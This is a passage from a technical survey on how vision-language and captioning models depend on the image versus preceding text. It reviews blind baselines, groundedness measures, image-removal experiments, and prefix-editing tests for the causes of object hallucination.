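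Of the three questions in the previous section, the consistency scores address which input predicts a word. They don't show what would have happened with a different input, since neither score involves changing the caption model's input. Rohrbach and colleagues came closer to a causal test when they looked at the words that typically precede hallucinations and at how a caption continues once a hallucinated word is blocked.

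### How good the language-only model has to be

All such comparisons depend on the quality of the language-only model. If it misses patterns that a better model would have found, words that can be predicted from text alone will seem to require the image.

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, created the FOIL-COCO test by taking human captions from MSCOCO and replacing one noun in each with the name of a similar object that was not in the image, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle". A model is given an image and a caption and must classify the caption as correct or altered. The test contains 297,268 pairs of original and altered captions for 97,847 images.

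Shekhar and colleagues tried to make the task impossible without the image. They used different word pairs for training and testing so that models could not memorise which replacements occur. From the possible altered captions, they kept the one to which an existing captioner assigned the highest probability. To check the result, they trained a "blind" baseline, an LSTM that receives only the caption. Its accuracy was 55.62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It classified most captions as unaltered and recognised only 25.04 per cent of the altered ones. The best model with access to the image reached 64.14 per cent, and people reached 92.89 per cent. Shekhar and colleagues concluded that language cues alone were not enough.

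Madhyastha, Wang and Specia (2018), in *Defoiling Foiled Image Captions*, repeated the experiment with other models and reached a different conclusion:

| Information available | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | LSTM, Shekhar and colleagues | 55.62 |
| Caption only | LSTM, Madhyastha and colleagues | 85.07 |
| Caption only | Word list | 89.33 |
| Image only | Classifier on general image features | 50.01 |
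| Caption and image | Word list with general image features | 88.42 |
| Caption and image | Word list with the objects found by a detector | 95.14 |

The word list records which words a caption contains and ignores their order. A small network trained on it detected altered captions far better than the original LSTM, and better than Shekhar and colleagues' models that used the image. Madhyastha and colleagues found that in 96.56 per cent of cases, the word that most influenced the network's decision was the one that had been swapped in, such as "ball" in "person on ball on sidewalk passing newspaper boxes". This is probably because some nouns appear more often as replacements than in genuine captions, so their presence alone suggests that a caption has been altered.

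How much the image seems to contribute therefore depends on the baseline. The model that combines words and detected objects beats the weak LSTM by about 40 percentage points, and nearly all of this gain would be credited to the image. It beats the word list by about 6. Similarly, if Rohrbach and colleagues' LSTM predicted captions poorly, it will have ranked some words too low, and errors that came from the language prior will have had a low language consistency.

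Blind baselines are also easy to misread when one compares types of words. Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues, in *Vision and Language Integration*, extended the test to other parts of speech:

| Altered word | Caption only (%) | Best attention model with the image (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 57.39 | 64.46 | 7.1 |
| Verb | 77.90 | 81.79 | 3.9 |
| Adjective | 83.10 | 86.00 | 2.9 |
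| Preposition | 70.88 | 74.91 | 4.0 |
| Adverb | 54.62 | 53.40 | −1.2 |

Shekhar and colleagues filtered the noun captions to remove easy cases, but could not do the same for the other parts of speech because too few examples would have remained. The figures therefore reflect how they made the altered captions as well as how captions work, and don't establish that adjectives depend on language more than nouns do.

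A blind baseline also differs from a language prior in the sense used here, because it reads the whole caption, including the words after the altered one, and has learned specifically to detect alterations. Its accuracy shows that a test can be passed without the image, but not whether a model that has the image ignores it.

### A matched language-only model

Groundedness, too, comes out too high when the language-only model knows little about captions. A formula for the average shows how the errors of both models enter:

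$$\text{estimated groundedness} = \text{true groundedness} + D_L - D_V$$

*D<sub>L</sub>* is the average number of bits by which the language-only model falls short of the best possible prediction from the prefix. *D<sub>V</sub>* is the same shortfall for the caption model, which has both the prefix and the image. Neither can be negative. A general language model has a large *D<sub>L</sub>* because it assigns too little probability to caption phrases like "a plate of food with", while the caption model's *D<sub>V</sub>* is small. If the two models have similar weaknesses, *D<sub>L</sub>* and *D<sub>V</sub>* largely cancel out.

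Haley and colleagues used PaliGemma as the caption model in their matched pair. It turns an image into 256 visual tokens and passes them to the language model Gemma-2B. They used a version that its developers had fine-tuned (trained further) on COCO-35L, a set of mostly machine-translated MSCOCO captions in 35 languages.

For the language-only model, the researchers took the general version of PaliGemma, before its training on COCO-35L, and fine-tuned it on the COCO-35L captions without the images. It therefore differed from the captioning model mainly in whether it had the images during the last stage of training. Leaving the image out of the captioning model would have been simpler, but its decoder behaved "degenerately" without one, probably because it had adapted to receiving visual tokens. Its output would reflect how it reacts to an unfamiliar input more than which words usually follow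 the prefix.

Haley (2025), in *A computational approach to typological comparative concepts for lexicality*, gives figures that show how much difference this makes. They compare how well three models predict English captions, with lower values for better predictions:

| Test captions (English) | PaliGemma with the image | Matched language-only model | Unmatched Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-35L | 1.73 | 3.62 | 4.74 |
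| Crossmodal-3600 | 3.51 | 5.72 | 4.88 |

The thesis calls these values perplexities, but some of its values for other languages are below 1, which a perplexity cannot be. They are more likely to be average surprisals per token. If so, subtracting them gives the average groundedness. For COCO-35L this is 1.89 with the matched model and 3.01 with Gemma-2B, so using Gemma-2B, the unmatched model, would make the image look about 60 per cent more informative.

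The second row gives less reassuring results, for the English captions in Crossmodal-3600, a separate collection of 3,600 images with captions by fluent speakers of 36 languages. In most languages, the matched model predicted the captions better than Gemma-2B did, but it did worse in English, Russian and a few others. In English, this was presumably because it had become too specialised in the MSCOCO style. The average groundedness of the English captions is 2.21 with the matched model and 1.37 with Gemma-2B. PaliGemma had been fine-tuned on the same MSCOCO captions and may have suffered in the same way, so the matched pair could still give the fairer comparison, but the absolute level of groundedness on this collection is uncertain.

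*Grounded and Well-rounded* (2023) trained populations of models on different kinds of input, then selected groups with similar accuracy so that differences between groups would reflect the input rather than model quality. Models from different groups agreed with one another less than models trained under the same conditions. Using many models of each kind also helps separate the effect of the input from chance differences between training runs, which a comparison between one classifier and one LSTM cannot do.

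Even a well-matched language-only model is a separate network, so its estimate of how predictable a word is from the prefix may differ from the caption model's own expectations. Haley and colleagues also measured groundedness on captions written by people, which they fed to both models by teacher forcing. Their results therefore indicate which words in human captions depend on the picture. They don't directly explain the caption model's hallucinations, because the data include none.

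### Groundedness by word class

Haley and colleagues labeled each word's part of speech with an automatic tagger and averaged the groundedness of each class across 30 languages. Their data came from Crossmodal-3600, the validation part of COCO-35L, and Multi30K, which has English captions with human translations into four languages.

Among the main word classes, nouns had the highest groundedness, followed by adjectives and then verbs. All three, along with proper nouns, numbers and adverbs, ranked above grammatical words such as articles, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions. Most grammatical words still gained a little from the image, but for conjunctions the gain was not reliably above zero, so the image seems to give little information about how many clauses a person will use to describe it.

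Still photographs show objects more clearly than events, which may explain part of the difference between nouns and verbs. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) illustrates this with a story told in pictures. Seeing the picture made "hut" much less surprising. "Sleeping" remained surprising because the picture did not explicitly show it, and so did "bad", a judgement that the picture does not settle. Verbs might score higher with video instead of photographs.

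Prepositions were no more grounded than other grammatical words, and were often less so. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Focusing Where Vision Matters* that the image helps particularly with spatial relations. Both findings can be true if the image helps with words such as "under" and "behind" but hardly with "of", since the average for prepositions includes both kinds of word. Haley and colleagues leave this question for later research.

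The average groundedness of English words agrees only moderately with people's ratings of concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something physical. The rank correlation was 0.37, and rose to 0.61 when the researchers divided groundedness by the word's surprisal without the image. Some of the remaining disagreements come from the prefix. "Polar" has high groundedness because in these captions it always begins "polar bear", so it is the first word to identify the animal. "Photo" names a concrete thing but has very low groundedness because so many captions begin with "A photo of".

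In a later study of Japanese, Haley and colleagues checked whether a difference in groundedness was just a difference in predictability. Japanese has one class of adjectives that behaves more like nouns and another that behaves more like verbs. The noun-like adjectives had an average groundedness of 3.41 bits, compared with 1.98 for the verb-like ones. After allowing for differences between individual words and for their position in the caption, the gap was 0.89 bits, with a standard error of 0.40. The researchers found no significant difference between the two classes in the language-only model's surprisal, which they took to mean that the effect does not come from that model alone.

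The evidence for that is weaker than it sounds. The estimated gap in surprisal was 1.17 bits, larger than the gap in groundedness, and it missed significance only because the estimate was less precise (standard error 0.77). The noun-like adjectives may well be harder to predict from the text, which would leave more for the image to explain.

Comparing languages is even harder. Haley tested whether verbs are more grounded in languages whose adjectives behave like verbs, but did not find the expected pattern with current models and data. Average groundedness can differ between two languages because the models are better at one of them, even if speakers describe the pictures in the same way.

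Word class is also a poor guide to individual words. Haley and colleagues found that it accounted for 57 per cent of the variation between averages for each class, language and caption collection, but only 12 per cent of the variation between individual words in context.

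## Removing or replacing the whole image

Researchers can run the captioning model twice on the same text, once with the correct image and once with the image removed or replaced. This doesn't require a separate language-only model. The weights and text are the same in both runs, so any difference in the predictions comes from the image input.

The experiment starts with a finished caption, usually one the model wrote for the image. The researcher feeds the caption back to the model along with the image, using teacher forcing, and records the next-word probabilities at every position. A second pass repeats this with no image, a noisy image or an unrelated image (a foil). The researcher can then compare the two probabilities of the caption's actual next word, which gives that word's groundedness, or measure how far apart the two full distributions are.

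The caption text has to be the same in the runs with and without the image, because the model would otherwise soon write different sentences. If it wrote "A plate of food" with the image and "A man standing in" without it, its predictions for the fifth word would differ mainly because the prefixes differ. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, treat this divergence as noise that hides the image's effect.

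### Foil images and gradients

Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2018) made early use of this design in *Quantifying the amount of visual information used by neural caption generators*. They tested the four recurrent architectures from their earlier comparison (init-inject, pre-inject, par-inject and merge), all trained on MSCOCO. They paired each test image with a foil, which was the test image whose feature vector pointed in the most different direction. They reported results for captions of nine words, the most common length, and found the same pattern at other lengths.

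Replacing the image changed the output most at positions where nouns are common, especially the second word (77 per cent nouns) and the last word (89 per cent). In a caption such as "a man is riding a wave on a surfboard", these words are "man" and "surfboard".

Tanti and colleagues also measured the gradient of the next word's probability with respect to each number in the image's feature vector, and averaged the absolute values. A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes very slightly. The gradients peaked at the same two positions. They were smaller at the last word than at the second, even though the last word was more often a noun, so the image seemed to matter less as the caption went on.

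The merge design keeps the image outside the recurrent network, so the network cannot lose image information, yet the gradient declined in this design too. Tanti and colleagues therefore attributed part of the decline to the prefix, which predicts the next word better as it grows. The gradient fell much more steeply in the init-inject design, where the image only sets the first hidden state, and they suspected that the recurrent network was also losing image information there. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (Tanti, 2019) again found that the image lost its influence quickly in init-inject and much more slowly in merge. In the 2018 experiment, however, replacing the image changed the final word probabilities by similar amounts in all four designs.

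The output was about ten times as sensitive to the previous word as to the image. The two gradients have different units, so this ratio does not show that language mattered ten times as much. The image vector consists of 4,096 numbers from an image classifier, while the word vector has its own length and scale. If every image feature were multiplied by ten and the weights applied to those features were divided by ten, the network would write the same captions, but its gradient with respect to the image would be a tenth as large. The thesis also gives separate gradients for the original image vector and for the smaller vector the network converts it into, and nothing determines which one to compare with the gradient for a word.

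A gradient also describes only tiny changes. If a picture makes "man" almost certain, a slight change to the picture hardly lowers the probability, so the gradient is close to zero even if a foil would remove "man" altogether. The previous word also has a grammatical role that has little to do with the choice of object. After "a", the next word has to be a noun or an adjective whatever the picture shows. It is safer to compare gradients for the same input at different positions, or to replace the input and measure the effect.

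### The prompt dependency measure

Favero and colleagues applied the method to a modern vision-language model. Their prompt dependency measure is the distance between the next-token distributions with and without the image. They mostly used the Hellinger distance, where *c* now includes the user's prompt as well as the prefix:

$$\text{PDM-H} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{w} \left(\sqrt{p(w \mid I, c)} - \sqrt{p(w \mid c)}\right)^2}$$

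The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. In the earlier invented example, the image raised the probability of "broccoli" from 0.01 to 0.40 and that of "fork" from 0.30 to 0.35. If all other words keep their relative proportions, the distance is 0.41 at the position of "broccoli" and 0.04 at the position of "fork".

Unlike groundedness, this measure does not depend on which word the model wrote. If the image strongly favours "broccoli" but random sampling produces "carrot", the value is still high. The measure therefore shows how much the image affects the prediction at a position, not whether the image supported the sampled word.

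In captions that LLaVA wrote for MSCOCO images, the Hellinger distance fell as the caption went on, and hallucinated objects became more frequent. Favero and colleagues estimated an exponential decline of 0.016 per token, which halves the distance about every 43 tokens. They also took the token the model ranked first with the image and recorded its rank without the image. Averaged over 5,000 captions, this rank approached 1 after about 30 tokens, so from then on the model would mostly have chosen the same token without the image. They called this a "fading memory effect" and built a decoding method to counteract it. Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *CRoPS*, found the same steep decline.

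In Favero and colleagues' results, the Hellinger distance after 30 tokens is still about 60 per cent of its starting value, according to the fitted curve. The image therefore continues to change the probabilities of many words, although it rarely changes which word is most probable.

The evidence for a link with hallucination is also indirect, because both were plotted against position in the caption. Captions tend to start with the main objects and move on to small or partly hidden ones, which are harder to recognise. Hallucinations could therefore become more frequent later in the caption even if the influence of the image stayed constant. A stronger test would take object words at the same position and compare hallucination rates between those with high and low values of the measure.

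### Has the model lost the image or already described it?

A falling distance has at least two possible explanations. The model may use the image less as more text accumulates, which is the fading-memory explanation. Or the prefix may already contain much of what the image would contribute, as in the "kitchen" example from Favero and colleagues, so the run without the image gets that information from the text. Anand and colleagues center their argument on the second explanation.

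The two explanations make different predictions for a word late in the caption that depends on something the text has not yet mentioned. Removing the image should have little effect on that word if the image's influence has faded, but it should still have a large effect if the prefix has only replaced the image as a source of the details it already describes.

Some evidence favours fading. On POPE, Favero and colleagues report a noticeable loss of image dependence, even though the only text between the image and the answer is a question that doesn't describe the picture. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, even when measured by the strongest value from any part of the network. But attention could also decline because the model has already written down what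 it needs from the image.

The most direct test comes from question answering. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B about artificial scenes, for example how many green objects were in one quarter of the picture. They blocked attention to the image from a chosen token onwards but kept the network's earlier computations. Accuracy fell when they did this before the response had named the colours needed for the answer, but they observed no loss when they did it afterwards.

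They also replaced the network's stored image data with data from an altered scene with a different number of objects of the relevant colour. This moved the answers towards the count in the altered scene, but only if the replacement was made before the response had stated the colours. The model had therefore been using the content of the image, and the loss of accuracy was not just due to the general disturbance of blocking part of the network.

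Text supplied by the researchers had a similar effect. When they provided a list of the objects with their colours, blocking the image did not harm the answers. Blocking it did harm the answers when the list left out the colours, or when the researchers supplied unrelated text of the same length instead. This suggests that the amount of intervening text is not enough on its own to make the image unimportant.

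The visible words are not the only place where visual information can survive. Osaka and colleagues gave the model the same 64-token opening of a response under two conditions. In one, the network could use the image while processing the question, and in the other it could not. They then blocked the image from token 65 onwards:

| Source of the 64-token opening | Image available during the question | Accuracy before → after blocking (%) | Loss (points) |
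|---|---|---|---|
| Run with the image available | Yes | 87 → 81 | 6 |
| Run with the image available | No | 80 → 66 | 14 |
| Run with the image blocked | Yes | 83 → 67 | 16 |
| Run with the image blocked | No | 69 → 33 | 36 |

For each opening, the loss was more than twice as large when the question had been processed without the image. The words were the same, so the difference must come from what the network had stored about the picture. The second run in Favero and colleagues' experiments never receives the image, so it has no such stored information. Whatever it still predicts correctly about the picture comes from the words of the caption or from the language prior.

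The before-and-after test covers only one model and an artificial counting task, and the model may have settled on an answer for other reasons by the time it has named the colours. Answering a question also takes only a few facts, whereas a caption keeps moving to objects that the prefix has not described. Captions do seem to need the image for longer. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) reports that removing the visual tokens after an early layer badly damaged captions in every model tested, but harmed one-token answers less.

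Stories written by people also point towards absorption. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* used Gemma 3 to measure surprisal in illustrated stories in 13 languages, with and without the pictures and the preceding text. As a story went on, adding the pictures had less and less effect on how evenly surprisal was spread over the words. Each paragraph had its own picture, so growing distance from one early image cannot explain this. More probably, the earlier text already contained much of what the new picture showed. The study also found that pictures reduced surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, so their influence seems to return when the text turns to something new.

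Absorption probably explains much of the decline, since relevant text reduces the need for the image and irrelevant text mostly does not. Some fading may also occur, as it seems to in the init-inject captioners. Separating the two in captioning would require looking specifically at late words that name something new, rather than averaging over all words at a position.

### Influence on a few words

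A caption written by a person shows how much such an average can hide. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* gives the surprisal of each word in "A polar bear is swimming":

| Word | Without the image (bits) | With the image (bits) | Groundedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.34 | 10.45 | −0.11 |
| polar | 7.87 | 0.49 | 7.38 |
| bear | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
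| is | 0.98 | 1.43 | −0.45 |
| swimming | 2.95 | 0.39 | 2.56 |

The image raised the probability of "polar" from 0.4 to 71 per cent, and this word accounts for 78 per cent of the total gain. "Bear" gained almost nothing because it was already easy to predict after "polar". "Swimming" comes last but gained 2.56 bits, because the first four words don't indicate what the bear is doing. The two columns of surprisals come from different models, PaliGemma and its matched language-only counterpart, so small differences such as the one for "A" may reflect the models rather than the image.

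The same study found that images spread surprisal more evenly across each caption in nearly all of the 30 languages it tested. An image mostly helps with words that were hard to predict, so it lowers the highest surprisal values. Telugu was an exception on both of the study's measures and Arabic on one, possibly because the models handle these languages less well.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar concentration in text written by models. They had LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL describe images from AMBER, a test for hallucinations, and subtracted each token's log probability without the image from its log probability with it. The difference was near zero for most tokens, and a small share of tokens accounted for a disproportionate part of the total. In the data used to calibrate their method, the log probabilities of the most affected 5 per cent of tokens changed by at least 2.3 for LLaVA-1.5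 and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-VL. With natural logarithms, these thresholds correspond to changes in probability by factors of about 10 and 20.

The large differences were spread over the whole length of the responses. This fits better with a model that uses the image whenever it names something new than with one in which the image's influence runs out partway through.

The paper gives 0.435 as the upper limit for the least affected 5 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's tokens, which fits this account badly. It would mean that the other 95 per cent changed by more than 0.435, which is a factor of about 1.5 and not very close to zero. The mismatch may be because the calibration data differ from the AMBER responses, or the figure may be a mistake, so the exact degree of concentration is uncertain.

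It is also unclear whether hallucinations occur where the image has little influence. Zhang and colleagues' method corrects the model more strongly at tokens where the image changes the prediction more. On average, it applied stronger corrections to hallucinated objects than to correctly named ones, which suggests the image had a larger effect on the hallucinated ones. However, the method also limits its corrections where the model is confident. If the model was less confident about hallucinated objects, this limit could explain some or all of the difference.

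### Words that the image makes less likely

In the polar bear caption, the picture made "is" slightly less likely. Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, treat such tokens as a separate group. They compare a token's probability with the clean image *I* and with a very noisy version *I\**:

$$d(w) = \frac{p(w \mid I, c) - p(w \mid I^*, c)}{\max\left[p(w \mid I, c),\; p(w \mid I^*, c)\right]}$$

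The result lies between −1 and 1. Tokens with a value of at least 0.25 are image-positive, those below −0.25 are image-negative, and the rest are image-invariant. A value of 0.25 means that the clean image multiplied the token's probability by 1.33, which corresponds to a groundedness of about 0.4 bits. In the polar bear caption, with the image missing instead of noisy, "is" has a value of −0.27 and counts as image-negative. The picture may have made "is" less likely by making other continuations more likely, such as "swimming" straight after "bear".

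These groups separate possible explanations for a hallucinated object. If the word is image-positive, something in the picture made it more likely, perhaps a similar shape or the surroundings. If it is image-negative, the model wrote it even though the picture made it less likely, which would be good evidence for a dominant language prior. An image-invariant hallucination is harder to interpret, because the picture may have been uninformative or the prefix may have already made the word likely.

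Shen and colleagues applied the test to detailed descriptions of 500 MSCOCO images by a version of LLaVA-1.5. Image-invariant tokens named most of the hallucinated objects, but also most of the correct ones. Most image-negative tokens did not name objects. Clear cases of the model naming an object against the evidence of the picture therefore seem uncommon.

The definition makes many object names image-invariant. A token that already has a probability above 0.75 with the noisy image can't be image-positive, because its probability can't rise by a third. This affects multi-token names. In "Nintendo Wii console", only the first token, "N", and the last word depended on the image, because the tokens between them complete a familiar name. Favero and colleagues describe the same effect with "peanut butter", whose ending is predictable from "Peanut bu". A low value at such a token doesn't mean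 that the picture had no effect on which name the model produced.

Shen and colleagues also found that about 95 per cent of hallucinations occurred within three tokens of an image-invariant token, compared with about half for image-positive tokens. They concluded that language generation, rather than poor vision, was the main cause of these hallucinations. But image-invariant tokens are so common that almost any word has one nearby. If only 40 per cent of tokens were image-invariant and they were scattered at random, 95 per cent of all words would have one within three tokens on either side. The finding would support the conclusion only if correctly named objects were less often this close to image-invariant tokens.

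The researchers then changed how much each group of tokens counted in training. In all five of their main comparisons, giving more weight to image-negative tokens lowered CHAIR-S, a measure of hallucination, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Giving more weight to image-positive tokens increased the share of real objects that the captions mentioned, but CHAIR-S rose in two comparisons and fell in three.

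These were single training runs, and other changes had effects of similar size. For example, leaving out a random 10 per cent of the training data lowered CHAIR-S from 57.0 to 52.8 per cent in one of the same settings. The experiments therefore give only weak evidence about how each kind of token affects hallucination.

### Objects that are present and objects that are not

Instead of following the words in the caption, one can ask which objects the model favours at each position. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Revisit What You See*, had Qwen2.5-VL-7B describe 500 MSCOCO images and then repeated the predictions without the visual tokens, keeping the captions fixed. At every position they considered only 176 object words and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. They then recorded the highest score among the objects in the image and the highest among those that were not:

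| Positions | Image | Present objects (%) | Absent objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 88,706 tokens | With | 24.49 | 20.24 |
| All 88,706 tokens | Without | 21.83 | 22.66 |
| 190 hallucinated objects | With | 32.00 | 36.44 |
| 190 hallucinated objects | Without | 30.26 | 35.23 |

Over all tokens, objects present in the image had a higher average score than absent objects when the model was given the image, and a lower one when it was not. The same reversal occurred in captions that contained a hallucination, so the image shifts the model towards objects that are really there even when the caption has errors.

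The averages overstate this shift. At the median position, the highest-scoring absent object still led by 3.3 points with the image, compared with 4.8 points without it. A photograph contains only a few of the possible objects, so the larger group of absent objects has more chances to include a high score. Most positions also call for a word such as "the" or "is", and the rescaling hides how unlikely any object was at those positions.

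At the 190 positions where the model named a hallucinated object, absent objects led both with and without the image. With the image, this follows from how Cho and Kim selected the positions. The model always chose its most probable token, so an absent object had to score highest at each one. The run without the image is more informative. Absent objects led by about 5 points, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between this lead and the one with the image. This fits the view that the text already favoured a wrong object and the image did not correct it.

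This does not establish that the text would have produced the same error, because the highest-scoring absent object without the image may not be the one in the caption. For example, if the caption contains "fork", the run without the image might have ranked "spoon" first. Testing individual errors would require the probability of the hallucinated word itself in both runs.

Cho and Kim also found that, in 63 per cent of cases where the model hallucinated, at least one real object was among the 50 most probable tokens after its first choice, out of a vocabulary of about 152,000. They took this as a sign that the model still had the correct visual information. However, the real objects could include ones the caption had already named, which the text alone might keep probable.

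### Choosing what to put in place of the image

These studies removed the image in different ways, and each way leaves something different behind:

| Second run | What it leaves in place | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No visual tokens | Prompt and prefix | The model may behave abnormally without an image |
| Placeholders without visual content | Prompt, prefix and the usual length of the input | The placeholders may be unfamiliar too |
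| Blank image | A valid picture without objects | An empty picture is evidence against every object |
| Noisy image | Traces of the original picture | The result depends on the amount of noise |
| Foil image | A normal photograph | The photograph supports other words and may contradict the prefix |
| Blocked attention to the image | Everything the network has already stored | The stored information may include details of the picture |

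Cho and Kim removed all the visual tokens. This works only if the model can still predict text sensibly without them, and PaliGemma, for example, could not. Zhang and colleagues kept the usual number of image placeholders for models that require them, which avoids a sudden change in input length. The missing content may still affect the model's output in ways that have little to do with its language prior.

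The encoder processes a blank image like any other picture, but the model can also describe it as blank. Words such as "white" and "background" may become more likely, and object names less likely. The difference in the probability of "fork" between the original and blank images would then include the effect of a picture that visibly contains no objects.

A researcher who adds noise to the image has to choose how much. Shen and colleagues used step 900 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, where 1,000 leaves no trace of the original, because they wanted the model to perceive a little of the picture. Using less noise moves their measure towards zero. Noise probably also hides small objects before it hides the general layout and colours. A noisy image of a kitchen may therefore still suggest a sink, and the comparison would then underestimate the effect of scene context.

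A foil keeps the input normal, but it answers a different question from a missing image. In terms of probability, the language prior is an average over all the pictures that could go with the prefix:

$$p(w \mid c) = \sum_{I} p(I \mid c)\, p(w \mid I, c)$$

Each picture's weight depends on how well it fits the prefix. After "a plate of food with broccoli and a", photographs of meals get nearly all the weight and a street scene gets almost none. A model trained on matching pairs will rarely have had to continue those words when shown a street scene. Tanti and colleagues chose the most different image available as their foil, so their measurements include the effect of this conflict between picture and text.

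The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "fork" has a probability of 0.35 with the right image, 0.30 with no image and 0.02 with a street scene. The picture contributed only 0.2 bits compared with no image, which makes the word look like a product of the language prior, but 4.1 bits compared with the street scene, which makes it look strongly visual. A photograph of a different meal without a fork would be a more useful comparison, because it fits the prefix. If "fork" stayed at about 0.35 with several such photographs, the word probably wouldn't depend on the details of the original picture, although it might still depend on the picture showing a meal.

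## Changing the preceding words while the image stays the same

Removing the image shows how much a word depends on the picture. To see how much it depends on the preceding words, researchers can change those words and keep the image the same. If replacing "broccoli" with another word makes "fork" much less likely, then the word "broccoli" contributed to the prediction of "fork", at least in that caption.

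### Words that tend to come before hallucinated objects

Rohrbach and colleagues noticed patterns that suggest such a test. Hallucinated objects appeared, on average, at position six of nine, so several earlier words could usually have prompted them. "Sitting" and "top" often preceded a "dining table" that wasn't there, as in "A pile of luggage sitting on top of a table". "Kitchen" often preceded a hallucinated "sink", and "laying" a hallucinated "bed".

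These patterns don't prove that the words caused the errors, because the image usually suggests the same object. Rohrbach and colleagues found that captioners also tended to mention absent laptops when the image contained cats, and absent chairs when it contained dogs. Occasionally, the scene offers little support for the false object. Two captioners described cats in a bathroom as "A couple of cats laying on top of a bed". The wording is the more likely source of that error, unless the models mistook something in the room for a bed.

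Grammar may sometimes trigger a hallucination. *TruthPrInt* (2025) gives the example of a picture that shows only a dog, with the caption "The image shows a dog running to the house." After "to", the sentence needs a destination, so the model has to name something. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) compared sentences that begin with "The" and "A", and found that the nouns after "The" were hallucinated much less often. It suggests that "The" stabilises the next noun. But "The" often refers to something the caption has already mentioned, while "A" usually introduces a new object, which is riskier. Swapping the article in the same prefix would help decide between these explanations.

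Hallucinations also tend to appear later in captions, which is ambiguous in the same way. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) divided 1,500 LLaVA-1.5 captions into 4,989 claims. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 4.1 per cent in a caption's first claim to 6.8 per cent in the second, 9.7 per cent in the third and 17.9 per cent from the fourth onwards.

The link is strong enough to help detect errors. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a random hallucinated object came later than a random correct one about 83 per cent of the time in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B. None of seven detection methods, most of which inspect the network's internal values, identified the hallucinated object more often than that.

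But when the researchers asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, hallucinations came much earlier. This suggests that part of the rise in hallucinations towards the end of a caption comes from the order in which models mention things, rather than from how much they have already written.

### A test for a suspected trigger

Anyone who can read a model's word probabilities can test a trigger directly:

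1. Take a caption with a hallucinated object and cut it just before that word. For "A kitchen with a stove and a sink", the prefix is "A kitchen with a stove and a".
2. Give the model the image and this prefix by teacher forcing, and record the log probability of the target word, "sink".
3. Edit the prefix, leave the image and the user's prompt unchanged, and record the log probability again.
4. Repeat the measurement with control edits, and with captions in which the object really is in the picture.
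5. Average over many captions, because a single one may be unusual.

Several kinds of edit are possible, and they test different things:

| Edit | Prefix before "sink" | What a change in the probability of "sink" would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the suspected trigger | A kitchen with a | Mentioning the stove mattered |
| Replace it with a neutral word | A room with a stove and a | Naming the room as a kitchen mattered |
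| Paraphrase | A kitchen that has a stove and a | The exact wording mattered |
| Insert a false object | A kitchen with a stove, a bed and a | One error can affect the next object |
| Use another image's prefix | A brown dog sitting on top of a | The picture of the kitchen is not enough without a suitable text |

With *c* for the original prefix and *c′* for the edited one, the size of the effect in bits is:

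$$\text{effect} = \log_2 p(w \mid I, c) - \log_2 p(w \mid I, c')$$

Suppose that "sink" has a probability of 0.50 after the original prefix, 0.25 after "A room with a stove and a", and 0.46 after the paraphrase. Replacing "kitchen" then has an effect of 1 bit, and the paraphrase has an effect of 0.12 bits. If any small edit disturbs the model about as much as the paraphrase does, about 0.9 bits of the first effect come from the word "kitchen". These edits replace whole words, whereas Tanti measured gradients with respect to the previous word, which describe only the effect of tiny changes.

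When an object name consists of several tokens, the sum of their log probabilities is the log probability of the whole name. *Focus Matters* (2026) uses the average per token instead, which keeps long names from dominating the results. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026) uses only the first token, which is simpler but can confuse names that start with the same token. Using the same measure before and after the edit matters more than which measure is chosen.

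An effect of the prefix is not necessarily an effect of the language prior. If *G(c)* is the groundedness of the target word after prefix *c*, the effect has two parts:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(w \mid I, c)}{p(w \mid I, c')} = \log_2 \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c')} + \big[G(c) - G(c')\big]$$

Changing the preceding words can change both the language prior and how much the image adds. Replacing "kitchen" with "room" may make "sink" less expected from the text, but it may also change how the model interprets the picture, such as whether it treats a steel surface as a sink or a table. Separating the two effects requires editing the image as well as the words.

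### Controls

Almost any edit will change the probabilities a little, so the effect of replacing the suspected trigger needs to be compared with the effect of equal-sized edits elsewhere in the prefix. A fair control replaces another word of the same class. If replacing "stove" with "cooker" lowers the probability of "sink" as much as replacing "kitchen" with "room" does, there is no evidence that "kitchen" has a special effect.

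The edited prefix also has to fit the target grammatically. If a researcher deletes "to the" from "a dog running to the", then "house", "park" and "car" all become very unlikely, because the sentence no longer needs a noun. Articles cause a similar problem in English, since "a stove and an" can be followed by "oven" but not by "sink". One remedy is to record the probabilities of other suitable objects and check whether the target's probability falls further than theirs.

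The edited sentence should also still describe the same thing. Changing "a man riding a" to "a man wearing a" makes "surfboard" less likely, because the next word should now be an item of clothing. Changing "a cat on a" to "a cat under a" shifts the description to a different part of the image, where another word may be correct. Even a model that relied entirely on the image would change its prediction in both cases. It is safer to change how the caption describes something mentioned earlier and keep the words that link it to the target.

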